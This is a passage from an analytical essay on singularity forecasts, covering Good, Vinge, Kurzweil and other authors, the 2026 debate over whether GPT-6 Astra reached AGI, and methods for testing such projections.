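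The curves also don't specify what the future milestones will be. Boyer's list ended with two undated future events: human activity devastates other species and the environment, and then humans disappear. Modis noted that the logistic dates of 2033 and 2078 could apply to these events, but he thought it more realistic to expect advances in AI and related fields by 2033, and teleportation or the creation of life by 2078. Another breakthrough as important as AI before 2040 would contradict his new curve, provided that the people who compile milestone lists could agree that it was that important.

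## Projecting from qualitative patterns in past events

Some of the best-known singularity projections rest on a qualitative argument that something like a past pattern, such as one kind of mind overtaking another, will happen again. They don't turn events into numbers, which the compiler of a list of milestones must do to get a date from it.

### Von Neumann's remark

The earliest of these projections is a single sentence in an obituary. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in human life. As an argument, with the missing steps filled in, it runs:

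1. Technology and the human way of life have been changing faster and faster.
2. They will continue to do so (unstated).
3. Human affairs in their present form can absorb only a limited pace of change (unstated).
4. History therefore appears to be approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

Ulam's sentence mentions neither a date nor intelligent machines, and Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. The exact wording is weak evidence for von Neumann's views, because Ulam summarised the conversation and didn't record who said what. In a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described his draft as uncorrected and written in haste, though he expected to have time for changes.

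Ulam also writes in the obituary that von Neumann knew ancient history in minute detail, and that this knowledge shaped his view of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region in which it was first defined. This works because a small piece of such a function determines the rest. History lacks this property, so a forecaster has to judge which causes will persist. Ulam found most of von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War and the events leading to it amazingly correct. Soon after the war, von Neumann also thought a new calamity extremely likely, but it didn't come.

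### Good's intelligence explosion

Good supplied the cause that von Neumann's remark lacks. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
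4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step is sound if people designed the first such machine, since a better designer should be able to improve on their work. The fourth also requires that the improvements don't shrink too quickly. If each redesign added half as much ability as the one before, an endless series of redesigns would add only twice as much as the first. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason to rule out this case. With the later equations for self-improving AI, whether improvements shrink too quickly becomes a question of measurement.

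Good also had to explain why anyone would build the first machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since people can make human brains by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent.

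Good (1962) had drawn a similar conclusion from evolution in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost.

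This precedent measures difficulty by the time evolution took, which is a poor guide to what engineers find hard. When Good wrote, computers could already play draughts, which lizards cannot do, but decades later robots still struggled with the movement and perception that come easily to lizards.

No step in Good's argument contains a date. In 1962 he offered 1978 "for what it is worth", and in 1965 he considered an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century. He had some loose technical grounds for expecting it so soon:

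- large computers would surely reach a billion pulses per second by 1980;
- at ten dollars per artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of a whole brain;
- the feats of people working closely with computers would attract large grants by about 1980.

Good's predicted date was wrong, but his description of the machine was largely accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once, trained partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and highly skilled in ordinary language. The leading AI systems of 2026 resemble this description, apart from the tiny radio transmitters he proposed as connections. He reasoned correctly about what such a machine would need, but this gave him very little basis for estimating how long people would take to build it.

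Good had also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, he wrote in 1962, machines would still be fantastically useful for retrieving information, translating and composing, but most of their work would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists. An associate editor of the volume added that some problems might remain unsolved for a long time even with a very good artificial intelligence.

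### Vinge's routes and his analogy

In an opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, Vinge argued that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass beyond human understanding. He calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Singularity Weblog's *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* credits it with the first use of the term in its present sense.

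The 1993 essay expands this into a fuller argument:

1. Technology will soon produce greater-than-human intelligence by at least one of several routes.
2. Such an intelligence will make progress much faster, partly by creating still more intelligent beings.
3. People cannot model a world that minds beyond their own are changing.
4. Soon after the first such mind appears, the human era will therefore end, and present models will fail.

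Vinge named four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge (2010) left biology out of the list of routes and added "Digital Gaia", in which sensors and computing power spread through people's surroundings. He thought the wide range of projects that might lead to a singularity was one of the strongest arguments that it is likely.

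That argument requires the routes to be largely independent. Four independent routes with a 30% chance each would give a 76% chance that at least one succeeds. If all four depend on one condition that has a 30% chance, the total cannot exceed 30%. Vinge's routes share such a condition. In 1993 he wrote that the first three depended largely on better hardware. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 2013), a reprint of the essay with additions from 2003, includes a later note that the biological route also depends on better hardware, indirectly.

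The second premise relies on an analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because they have to try things out in the world. People can imagine the consequences of an action before taking it, and Vinge estimated that they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Machines would run such simulations much faster still. He concluded that the new era would differ from the human past as radically as humans differ from other animals.

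Besides a likeness between two events, this analogy includes a cause, which is that fast trials in a model replace slow trials in the world. It omits a limit on that cause. A model helps only if it is accurate enough, and checking its accuracy usually requires experiments that faster thinking doesn't shorten. For example, even a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a biologist has to wait for cells to grow before it can compare the results with the model's predictions.

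The analogy is even less useful for estimating how long the transition would take. In a 2008 article for *IEEE Spectrum* that Gizmodo quotes, Vinge imagined a world transformed within hours. He based this partly on fast-spreading computer worms and partly on the rise of humans, who could bring about change orders of magnitude faster than other animals. But the rise of humans took far longer than hours, so it supports at most the claim that change would be much faster than before. In his 2003 additions, he also considered a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. The *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) describes a soft takeoff in which people might not even agree on when it began or ended.

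### Where the window of 2005 to 2030 comes from

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, "based largely on" the steady progress of computer hardware, for which he cited Moravec's *Mind Children*. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To prevent the deadline from being repeatedly postponed, Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

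The essay gives no calculation for the window, but it reports on an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel computers. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in 10 to 40 years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's window.

One minority at the workshop thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could make the gap as large as ten orders of magnitude. With a doubling every 18 months, hardware would match the brain in 15 years (2007) if the gap were three orders of magnitude and in 50 years (2042) if it were ten.

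Vinge also expected many false starts in software, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. If "substantially" means a hundred times, reaching that power would take another ten years at the same rate, which moves the workshop's range to 2012 to 2042. His window therefore seems to leave little time for the delay he predicted.

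Vinge thus combined two methods. He used the analogy with evolution to project what would happen after the first superhuman mind, and a hardware trend to project when that mind would appear. He kept the window in 2003 and again in 2010, when he noted that computing still seemed on track with Moravec's hardware projection. He was more cautious in a 2005 talk to the computing association USENIX, where he advised the audience to prepare several scenarios and watch for symptoms rather than accept any single grand projection. He still based three of his four scenarios on the future of Moore's law.

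### Metasystem transitions

A network that wakes up together with its users would merge many minds into one. In *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin called such mergers metasystem transitions. In each one, several systems join and a new level of control arises over them. For instance, single cells joined to form animals, in which a nervous system came to coordinate the other cells. Turchin also described the evolution of thought as a series of these transitions, in which reflexes came to control movement, learned associations to control reflexes, human thinking to control associations, and culture to control thinking.

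Heylighen applied the idea to the Internet. His reasoning amounts to this:

1. In the past, units that interacted closely have repeatedly merged into larger systems with a common control.
2. The Internet makes people and computers interact ever more closely.
3. They are therefore likely to merge into a higher-level system, which he calls the global brain.

He also proposed a mechanism in which people leave links, edits and ratings online, others build on them, and software that learns from these traces strengthens the useful connections, somewhat as a brain does.

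Vinge used similar precedents for his routes through human–computer cooperation. He cited the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that cooperation between organisms is a great driving force in evolution, and the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who speculated that life began as an accessory to growing crystals. Good expected machines to merge too. He wrote that if America and Russia each built one, the two would meet at a summit conference and presumably decide to connect into a single machine.

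Past mergers show that such transitions can happen and suggest what to look for beforehand, such as denser communication and a division of labour, but they don't provide a rate. Life remained single-celled for most of its history, and bacteria have lived in close contact for billions of years without becoming animals. Heylighen did not derive his date of around 2040 from these transitions.

It is also unclear what would count as a completed merger. An animal is a unit because its cells share a fate and natural selection acts on the whole. Vinge asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and thought this might be the most important issue for anyone hoping for a good long-term outcome. Without an answer, observers could disagree about whether the global brain already exists or ever will.

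### The choice of precedents

A forecast based on precedent depends on which precedent the author chooses. Vinge first compared the singularity to the rise of humans, which suggests a single new kind of mind that the old kinds cannot understand. In 2010 he thought a closer match might be the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, which suggests many new kinds of mind at once. The Cambrian explosion took millions of years, but he thought the coming era could bring as much variety in decades. Hanson instead chose the beginnings of farming and industry, which Vinge considered different in kind because the most capable actors remained human.

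The same precedent can also support opposite conclusions. Vinge inferred from the gap between animals and humans that people could not foresee a superhuman world. A contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* replied that other creatures survive among humans, often at our expense, by understanding only the aspects of human behaviour that matter to them, and that people might likewise draw simple but correct conclusions about superhuman minds.

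A more damaging problem is that these authors chose only transitions that happened. Estimating how often close interaction leads to a merger also requires counting the cases where it didn't, and those leave few traces. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised the whole story of the singularity as sweeping, dramatic, simple and wrong. He described it as the idea of exponential technological growth taken to its logical conclusion.

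Nordmann's description fits Vinge's dates better than Good's argument. If a machine can improve machine designs, it can do so whether computing power doubles every year or every decade, and Good's argument doesn't depend on any past transition repeating itself. A causal mechanism can therefore still operate after a trend stops holding. World population, for example, stopped following a hyperbolic curve in the twentieth century, but this did not refute Kremer's premise that more people have more ideas.

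The reply is sound, because the date was never part of Good's argument and its failure does not weaken the argument. But this also means that the passage of time cannot count against the argument. An author who relies only on the mechanism gives up the projection and keeps only the claim that a singularity is possible.

### Vinge's signs compared with 2026

Vinge described changes that people should see as the singularity approached, which makes his projection easier to check than Good's. A sign is informative only if it is more likely in a world heading for a singularity than in one that isn't. Good's term for this in his statistical work was the weight of evidence:

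log [P(sign if a singularity is coming) / P(sign if none is coming)].

If a sign has a 90% chance of appearing in the first case and 60% in the second, seeing it raises the probability of the first case from 50% to only 60%.

Vinge expected that, as the singularity approached, machines would replace people in ever more demanding work, leaving productive work to a shrinking elite until true technological unemployment arrived. By late 2026, this had happened for tasks much more than for whole jobs. AI systems had passed bar exams and could complete some software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, but people still directed the research at Anthropic, and mass unemployment had not followed.

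**Faster spread of ideas.** Vinge recalled that ideas took decades to enter the culture when he began writing, but by 1993 the delay seemed closer to 18 months. He admitted that he might just have been losing his imagination. There is no agreed way to measure this sign. Good's idea spread slowly. About sixty years passed between his article and METR's attempt to measure how much AI speeds up AI research inside a company.

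Science-fiction writers felt "an opaque wall across the future", and Vinge thought other creative people would come to share this difficulty. Comic-book writers had told him they worried about how to create spectacular effects once ordinary technology could produce anything visible. Image and video generators have brought that worry much closer to reality. It is more difficult to establish whether artists in general now find the future harder to imagine, and easily produced images would be likely even without a singularity.

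Vinge expected critics of machine intelligence to get favourable press coverage until hardware matched the brain. By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, large computer systems passed that level long ago, yet critics still have an audience. This is weak evidence against Vinge's account of public opinion and almost no evidence against a singularity, because the critics' popularity doesn't show that they are right.

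**Surprise.** He wrote that the decisive event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. Progress in AI has surprised experts, as Poggio's forecast about image description showed. But surprise gives no advance warning, and surprising advances also occur in technologies that never lead to runaway progress.

Vinge's signs that the singularity would not arrive are more useful, since they could have been evidence against his prediction. One was that hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the necessary design work. Price-performance has kept growing since then, though more slowly than Kurzweil expected.

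The other concerned software. In his 2003 additions, Vinge called this the strongest argument against a singularity: people might build powerful enough hardware but never organise it into a superhuman mind. His half-joking law for such a world was that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's. Computer chess has roughly followed this rule on the Elo scale, yet machines still overtook the world champion.

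He therefore recommended watching progress with large software projects and the use of biological principles in massively parallel systems. Both have moved in the direction he associated with a singularity. Neural networks, an idea borrowed from biology, run on thousands of processors at once and now write software. This sign is the most important of those he listed, because he had said in advance that failure here would mean no singularity. It is still compatible with AI that writes excellent code but remains worse than people at deciding what to investigate, which is the pattern METR reported in November 2026.

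## Why the projections are hard to test

Vinge lists signs to watch for before the singularity, but most projections give only a date. Even a precise date can be hard to test, because observers may disagree about whether the event has happened, and a correct date may be luck. An author whose prediction fails can also redefine the event.

### Nobody agrees on what would settle the matter

Most projections predict when human-level AI will arrive or depend on its arrival, and in September 2026 people disagreed about whether it had already arrived. They argued over the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the model had reached AGI but left users to decide whether it met the definition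 (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). That weekend, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Fortune, 2026).

Huang had already said so in March. According to Fortune (2026), an interviewer asked him when AI could build a technology company worth a billion dollars. He answered that it already could, adding that the company need not keep that value. In September he gave no definition.

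Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an AI system in unfamiliar games without instructions. The system has to discover the rules and the goal, preferably in few moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores, which differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long sessions.

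The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. At the lowest reasoning setting, Astra still scored 96.7% with the second harness, 34 points above its best result with the first. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect that OpenAI found in July with its earlier models. Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, since the standard harness compares models on equal terms and the other shows what a model can do with memory features designed for it. But if a forecaster had named 90% on ARC-AGI-3 as the threshold without naming a harness, the forecast would have been right with the second harness and, on the same day, wrong with the first.

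News coverage added to the confusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said it was not claiming Astra had this ability. The test's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize had also said when it launched the test, before it saw Astra's result, that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

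The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither a definition nor evidence. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports his argument that good benchmark results do not show that a system can generally do what people expect of human-like intelligence. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, Marcus thought Astra might meet one or two of the ten criteria he had drawn up with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of changing the standard, because he had also helped to develop another definition and because several of the ten criteria look more like superintelligence. The complaint about superintelligence is reasonable, but the one about the other definition is weaker, since the ten criteria come from a bet that Marcus and Brundage made in late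 2024, long before Astra existed.

OpenAI's charter sets another standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares this standard with Astra's results, which include 41.4% on a test of automating multistep workflows. Such a score cannot show whether Astra meets the standard, because the charter doesn't specify how to measure "most" work. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

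Forecasting panels have the same difficulty. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers two questions that sound almost equivalent. One group estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later. The forecasting site Metaculus runs separate questions on "weakly general" AI and general AI, and only the second requires a machine that can assemble a model car. Two panels may therefore give different dates even when their members agree about the technology.

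An apparent jump in machine ability would not prove that progress had accelerated. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence rises at a constant rate, but people notice differences near the human level much more than differences far below it. Machines therefore seem to make no progress for decades and then suddenly overtake us.

Some projections are easier to test than others. Anyone can check how much computation $1,000 buys, and statisticians count population and output every year, so projections based on these figures can be partly tested. A peak in innovation becomes visible only decades later, and only if the people compiling the data agree on what to count. A new milestone qualifies only once people agree that it is important. Coding tasks provide a good measure for forecasts of self-improving AI, but no one has observed the level of ability at which AI could automate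 research. Qualitative projections are the hardest to test, because no instrument can measure the limit to human understanding that Vinge had in mind.

### One history and at most one event

A method for dating the singularity can be checked against the event only once, because there can be only one first machine to surpass human intelligence. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain, by contrast, can be checked on hundreds of days.

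When a projection turns out to be correct, luck is hard to rule out. Suppose the singularity is equally likely to occur in any year of a century, and a forecaster counts as right if the predicted year is within five years of it. A forecaster who picks a year at random, away from the ends of the century, has an 11% chance of being right. If ten forecasters pick independently in this way, the chance that at least one is right is 69%.

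The published dates already cover most of the near future. Of the 21 analyses that AI Impacts lists, seven give or imply the years 2021, 2028, 2029, 2035, 2037 and 2040, with 2040 appearing twice. Every year from 2021 to 2040 is within three years of at least one of these dates, so if human-level AI arrives in that period, at least one projection will be close, whether or not its method is sound.

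Agreement between forecasters is weak support for their projections, because they often use the same evidence. Twelve of the 21 analyses rely at least partly on hardware progress or on the amount of hardware a brain-like machine would need. One of them, from 1993, uses both hardware and a hyperbolic curve of population growth, and gives 2035 for both. Agreement between two methods would be more persuasive if forecasters had chosen their data, thresholds and curves without knowing the dates others had reached.

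Forecasters can partly test a projection by making predictions that come due before the singularity. Trends in hardware and time horizons can be checked against each new system, and hyperbolas imply a population or output for every year. Logistic fits also imply yearly counts, although these change slowly near the peak. Milestone curves offer only a few checks per century until shortly before their end date. Arguments from past transitions offer the fewest checks. Hanson had two transitions from which to estimate the timing of a third, and Good had no previous intelligence explosion to draw on.

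### How many dates one author can choose from

An author chooses the quantity, the period, the curve and the rule for the date, and each choice multiplies the number of possible results. Suppose that someone considers six quantities (computation per dollar, population, output, innovations, patents and milestones) and three periods for each (the whole record, the time since the Industrial Revolution and the last fifty years). The author also has three thresholds in mind for each quantity, such as tenfold, hundredfold and thousandfold growth. The curves then offer these dates:

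| Curve | Possible dates | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | crossing of any of the three thresholds | 3 |
| Doubly exponential | crossing of any of the three thresholds | 3 |
| Hyperbola | crossing of any threshold, or the date of infinity | 4 |
| Logistic | inflection point, or 90% of the ceiling | 2 |

That makes 12 dates for each data series and period, and 6 × 3 × 12 = 216 in total. Many would lie in the past or come from curves that fit badly. Even if only one in ten remained after excluding these, the author could still choose among more than 20 dates, and readers usually see only one.

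Even a single method can produce a wide range of dates. A hardware projection can start from a 2022 graphics card, which provided about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second for $1,000. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ are both defensible estimates of the brain's operations per second, and data support doubling times of both 16 and 30 months. The necessary software might arrive with the hardware, or ten or twenty years later. Together, these reasonable assumptions give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 dates, from about 2028 to 2064.

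The most important choice in models of self-improving AI is the strength of the feedback. In Huebner's innovation counts it is the divisor, for the hyperbolas it is the period, and in qualitative arguments it is the precedent.

Milestone lists give the author the most freedom, because the author also chooses every data point. There are about 5.6 billion ways to pick 28 milestones from 40 candidates. Most of those lists would produce similar curves, but different choices among the most recent entries could move the projected date by decades, and recency bias can influence those choices even if the author isn't aiming for a particular year.

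Sandberg thought that models might matter less for their predictions than for showing how changes in assumptions affect the outcome. An author can apply this by publishing the dates for all reasonable combinations of assumptions instead of just one. The projection deserves more confidence if the dates cluster, but if they run from 2028 to 2064, the result is that whole range.

### A close fit does not choose between futures

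Authors often defend a curve by its high R², which in the simplest case is the square of the correlation between the curve and the data. Modis shows that a high correlation doesn't guarantee a good fit. Two straight lines, one almost vertical and one almost horizontal, are perfectly correlated, yet neither describes the other well.

Kurzweil had fitted an exponential to the output of the United States, with an R² close to 1. Modis fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to the same kind of data and compared them by chi-square, which adds up the squared deviations after scaling them by their expected size. The logistic fitted better, with a chi-square of 1,112 against 3,250 for the exponential (lower is better). Modis concluded that output had almost reached the midpoint of the logistic curve and that growth would slow from 2013.

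The comparison was less decisive than it looked. A logistic curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so the best logistic can never fit worse than the best exponential on the same measure. The usual chi-square test also treats each year's deviation as independent, but a recession depresses output for several years, so a long series contains fewer independent observations than data points. Under the logistic fit, the yearly increase in dollars should have shrunk after 2013, but the American economy added more inflation-adjusted output in the following decade than in the one before.

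Modis's example of American oil shows that even a visible slowdown may not reveal the ceiling. From 1859 to 1951, an exponential and a logistic described cumulative production about equally well. Production then fell below the exponential and followed the logistic closely for half a century. Under the logistic, yearly production should have kept falling, but new drilling techniques made oil in shale rock worth extracting, and yearly production passed its 1970 peak in 2018.

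Logistic projections are especially hard to test because their main conclusion is the ceiling, which early data barely constrain. Jin and colleagues' two best curves fitted almost equally well but projected opposite futures. Fits to milestones, population and output also easily achieve a high R². Price-performance data cover many doublings and can distinguish different past growth rates, but they don't establish whether the latest rate will last. Time-horizon data have the same limit and cover a much shorter period. Qualitative arguments have a similar problem, since an explanation that fits every past transition can be compatible with several different next ones.

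### Changing the event after a missed date

Forecasters should revise their dates when new evidence appears, but it is a problem if they redefine the predicted event so that a failed forecast counts as correct.

A fair test has to score the claim the author made at the time. The hyperbola of 1960 projected that world population would become infinite in November 2026, which did not happen. Someone who wanted to rescue the date could say that infinity stood for the arrival of AGI, which Huang had announced ten weeks before it. Johansen and Sornette's broader reading of a singularity as a change of regime would even permit this, but the 1960 equation had no variable for machines.

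The population equation is relatively hard to reinterpret later because it names a quantity. Hardware projections are also clear about price-performance, but "the singularity" can be redefined. Kurzweil kept the date of 2045 but changed his description of the event. A forecaster of self-improving AI can raise the time horizon required for an Automated Coder, and a supporter of a logistic curve can attribute continued growth to a new wave. Modis counted the absence of milestones predicted by the exponential as a failure, although a more generous compiler could have filled some of the gaps. Qualitative projections are the easiest to reinterpret after they fail, because even Vinge, who named a latest year, left the event vague.

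Sceptics can also move the standard. If they stop counting each new ability as intelligence once a machine has it, no result can ever confirm a projection. ARC Prize, by contrast, openly reported that one of its expectations had been wrong. It had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, but with the second harness Astra used fewer than the median tested person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize is now considering which abilities the next test should measure.

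### Back-tests of technology trends

Forecasts of some of the trends behind the projections can be tested on past data, although a forecast of the singularity itself cannot. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested how well simple extrapolation predicts the cost of technologies. They made forecasts using only the data available at a past date, then compared them with the actual costs. Because this tests prediction rather than fit, a curve gains no advantage from following random fluctuations in the earlier data.

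In "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (2016), Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, chemicals and household goods, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Each forecast extended the average of the five most recent yearly changes. They made forecasts from every possible starting year, up to 20 years ahead, for a total of 6,391.

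Farmer and Lafond treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a trend:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ is the average yearly change and n(t) is a random shock. As in Roodman's model of output, the series continues from wherever a shock leaves it. If the shocks are independent and m past changes go into the estimate of μ, the expected squared error after τ years is proportional to

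τ + τ²/m.

The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which the forecaster multiplies by the number of years ahead. The table gives the typical error, the square root of this expression, in units of one year's typical shock.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | Unlimited past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
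| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 4.5 |

When a forecast is based on five past changes, its typical error is about nine times as large for 20 years ahead as for next year. More data reduce the error, but shocks still accumulate. The observed squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version implies, because a good or bad year tends to affect the next one. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the predicted errors matched the observed errors well across almost the whole range. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast.

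"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" includes a real forecast of solar module prices after 2013. Extending the 10% yearly decline from 82 cents per watt gives about 27 cents for 2024. Modules cost roughly 10 cents per watt on the world market that year, well below the central forecast but inside its 95% range.

These results support the hardware part of a singularity projection. Transistor costs fell by about 39% a year, with a typical yearly shock of 24%. For that series of 37 yearly changes, the full error formula gives a typical error of about four years in the date at which costs reach the level forecast for 20 years ahead. Carlsmith's range for the computing power needed to match the brain covers four orders of magnitude, which would take 18 years to cross at the same rate. The hardware trend may therefore add less uncertainty to the projected date than the brain estimate does.

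The back-tests make extrapolation look slightly better than it is, because Farmer and Lafond used each complete series to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster at the time could not have known this. They excluded nuclear electricity, for instance, because its cost rose. Their forecasts also stopped at 20 years, while many singularity projections have covered 30 to 50 years. The tests did not include a threshold for intelligence or a curve that becomes infinite. Nordhaus instead tested whether the economy shows the mechanism of an explosion.

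### Scoring Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for others to score them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described the world of 2009, and in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) he assessed the results himself. He counted 147 predictions and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total.

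Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, obtained a much lower score in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results* (2013). He divided the same chapter into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. Fewer than half of the ratings were "true" or "weakly true". When Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, volunteers rated more than half of them outright false.

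The most obvious reason for the difference is that Kurzweil judged his own work and knew what he had meant. He was also more lenient about deadlines, since "essentially correct" included predictions that he expected to come true within a year or two. The wording of the predictions left further room for judgement. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would create most text by dictating to a computer. An assessor could give partial credit because dictation software worked in 2009, or call the prediction false because most text was not dictated. The two assessors also divided the chapter differently, and splitting one correct passage into several statements gives it more weight.

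Armstrong's scores are better evidence than Kurzweil's own because Armstrong's volunteers had no stake in the result, though they also had to interpret loosely worded predictions. Even a reliable percentage would be hard to judge without another forecaster's score on the same questions. Many of the 147 predictions also assume that computers will become smaller and cheaper, so they are not independent tests. Kurzweil's success in predicting the portable computers of 2009 supports his sense of hardware trends but offers little support for his projection of a singularity in 2045.

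### What an author would have to state in advance

Kurzweil made one much more testable prediction in 2002, when he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The rules call for three judges, three human competitors and two-hour interviews. To pass, the machine has to convince at least two judges and rank as human as often as most of the competitors do. These rules prevent either man from redefining success, but the bet doesn't test a whole theory of the singularity. Kapor gave no date for human-level AI and did not make clear whether he expected it at all, so AI Impacts left him off its list of forecasts, and a loss for Kurzweil would not confirm any other date.

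A testable projection needs five statements before the data come in:

- **The measure.** For time horizons, this includes the tasks, the success rate, the harness, the organisation that runs the test and whether unreleased models count.
- **The threshold.** The author has to name the value that counts as the event, or as a required step towards it.
- **The interval.** A range of years with a probability, such as 80%, shows how wrong the author expects to be.
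- **The rival curve.** It should fit the present data about as well but imply a different future.
- **The date of divergence.** This is when the two forecasts differ by more than the measurement error.

An example shows how much the last two requirements matter. Suppose the 50% time horizon was 16 hours in May 2026 and one forecaster expects it to double every four months. Another agrees on the current value and growth rate but expects a logistic curve with a ceiling of 160 hours, about a working month.

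| Date | Exponential, hours | Logistic, hours |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 32 | 31 |
| January 2027 | 64 | 55 |
| May 2027 | 128 | 85 |
| January 2028 | 512 | 134 |
| May 2028 | 1,024 | 147 |

If a measurement can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the forecasts must differ by more than a factor of four before one result can distinguish them. They reach that gap around February 2028. The forecasters could agree now that a measured horizon above 320 hours on that date would count against this logistic curve, and that one below 250 hours would count against the exponential. A result in between would count against neither.

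Such a test would reject only the curve with that ceiling. With a ceiling ten times higher, the forecasts would not diverge until about February 2029. A supporter of logistic growth can always propose a higher ceiling after a failed test, but each new curve would also have a date at which it could be rejected.
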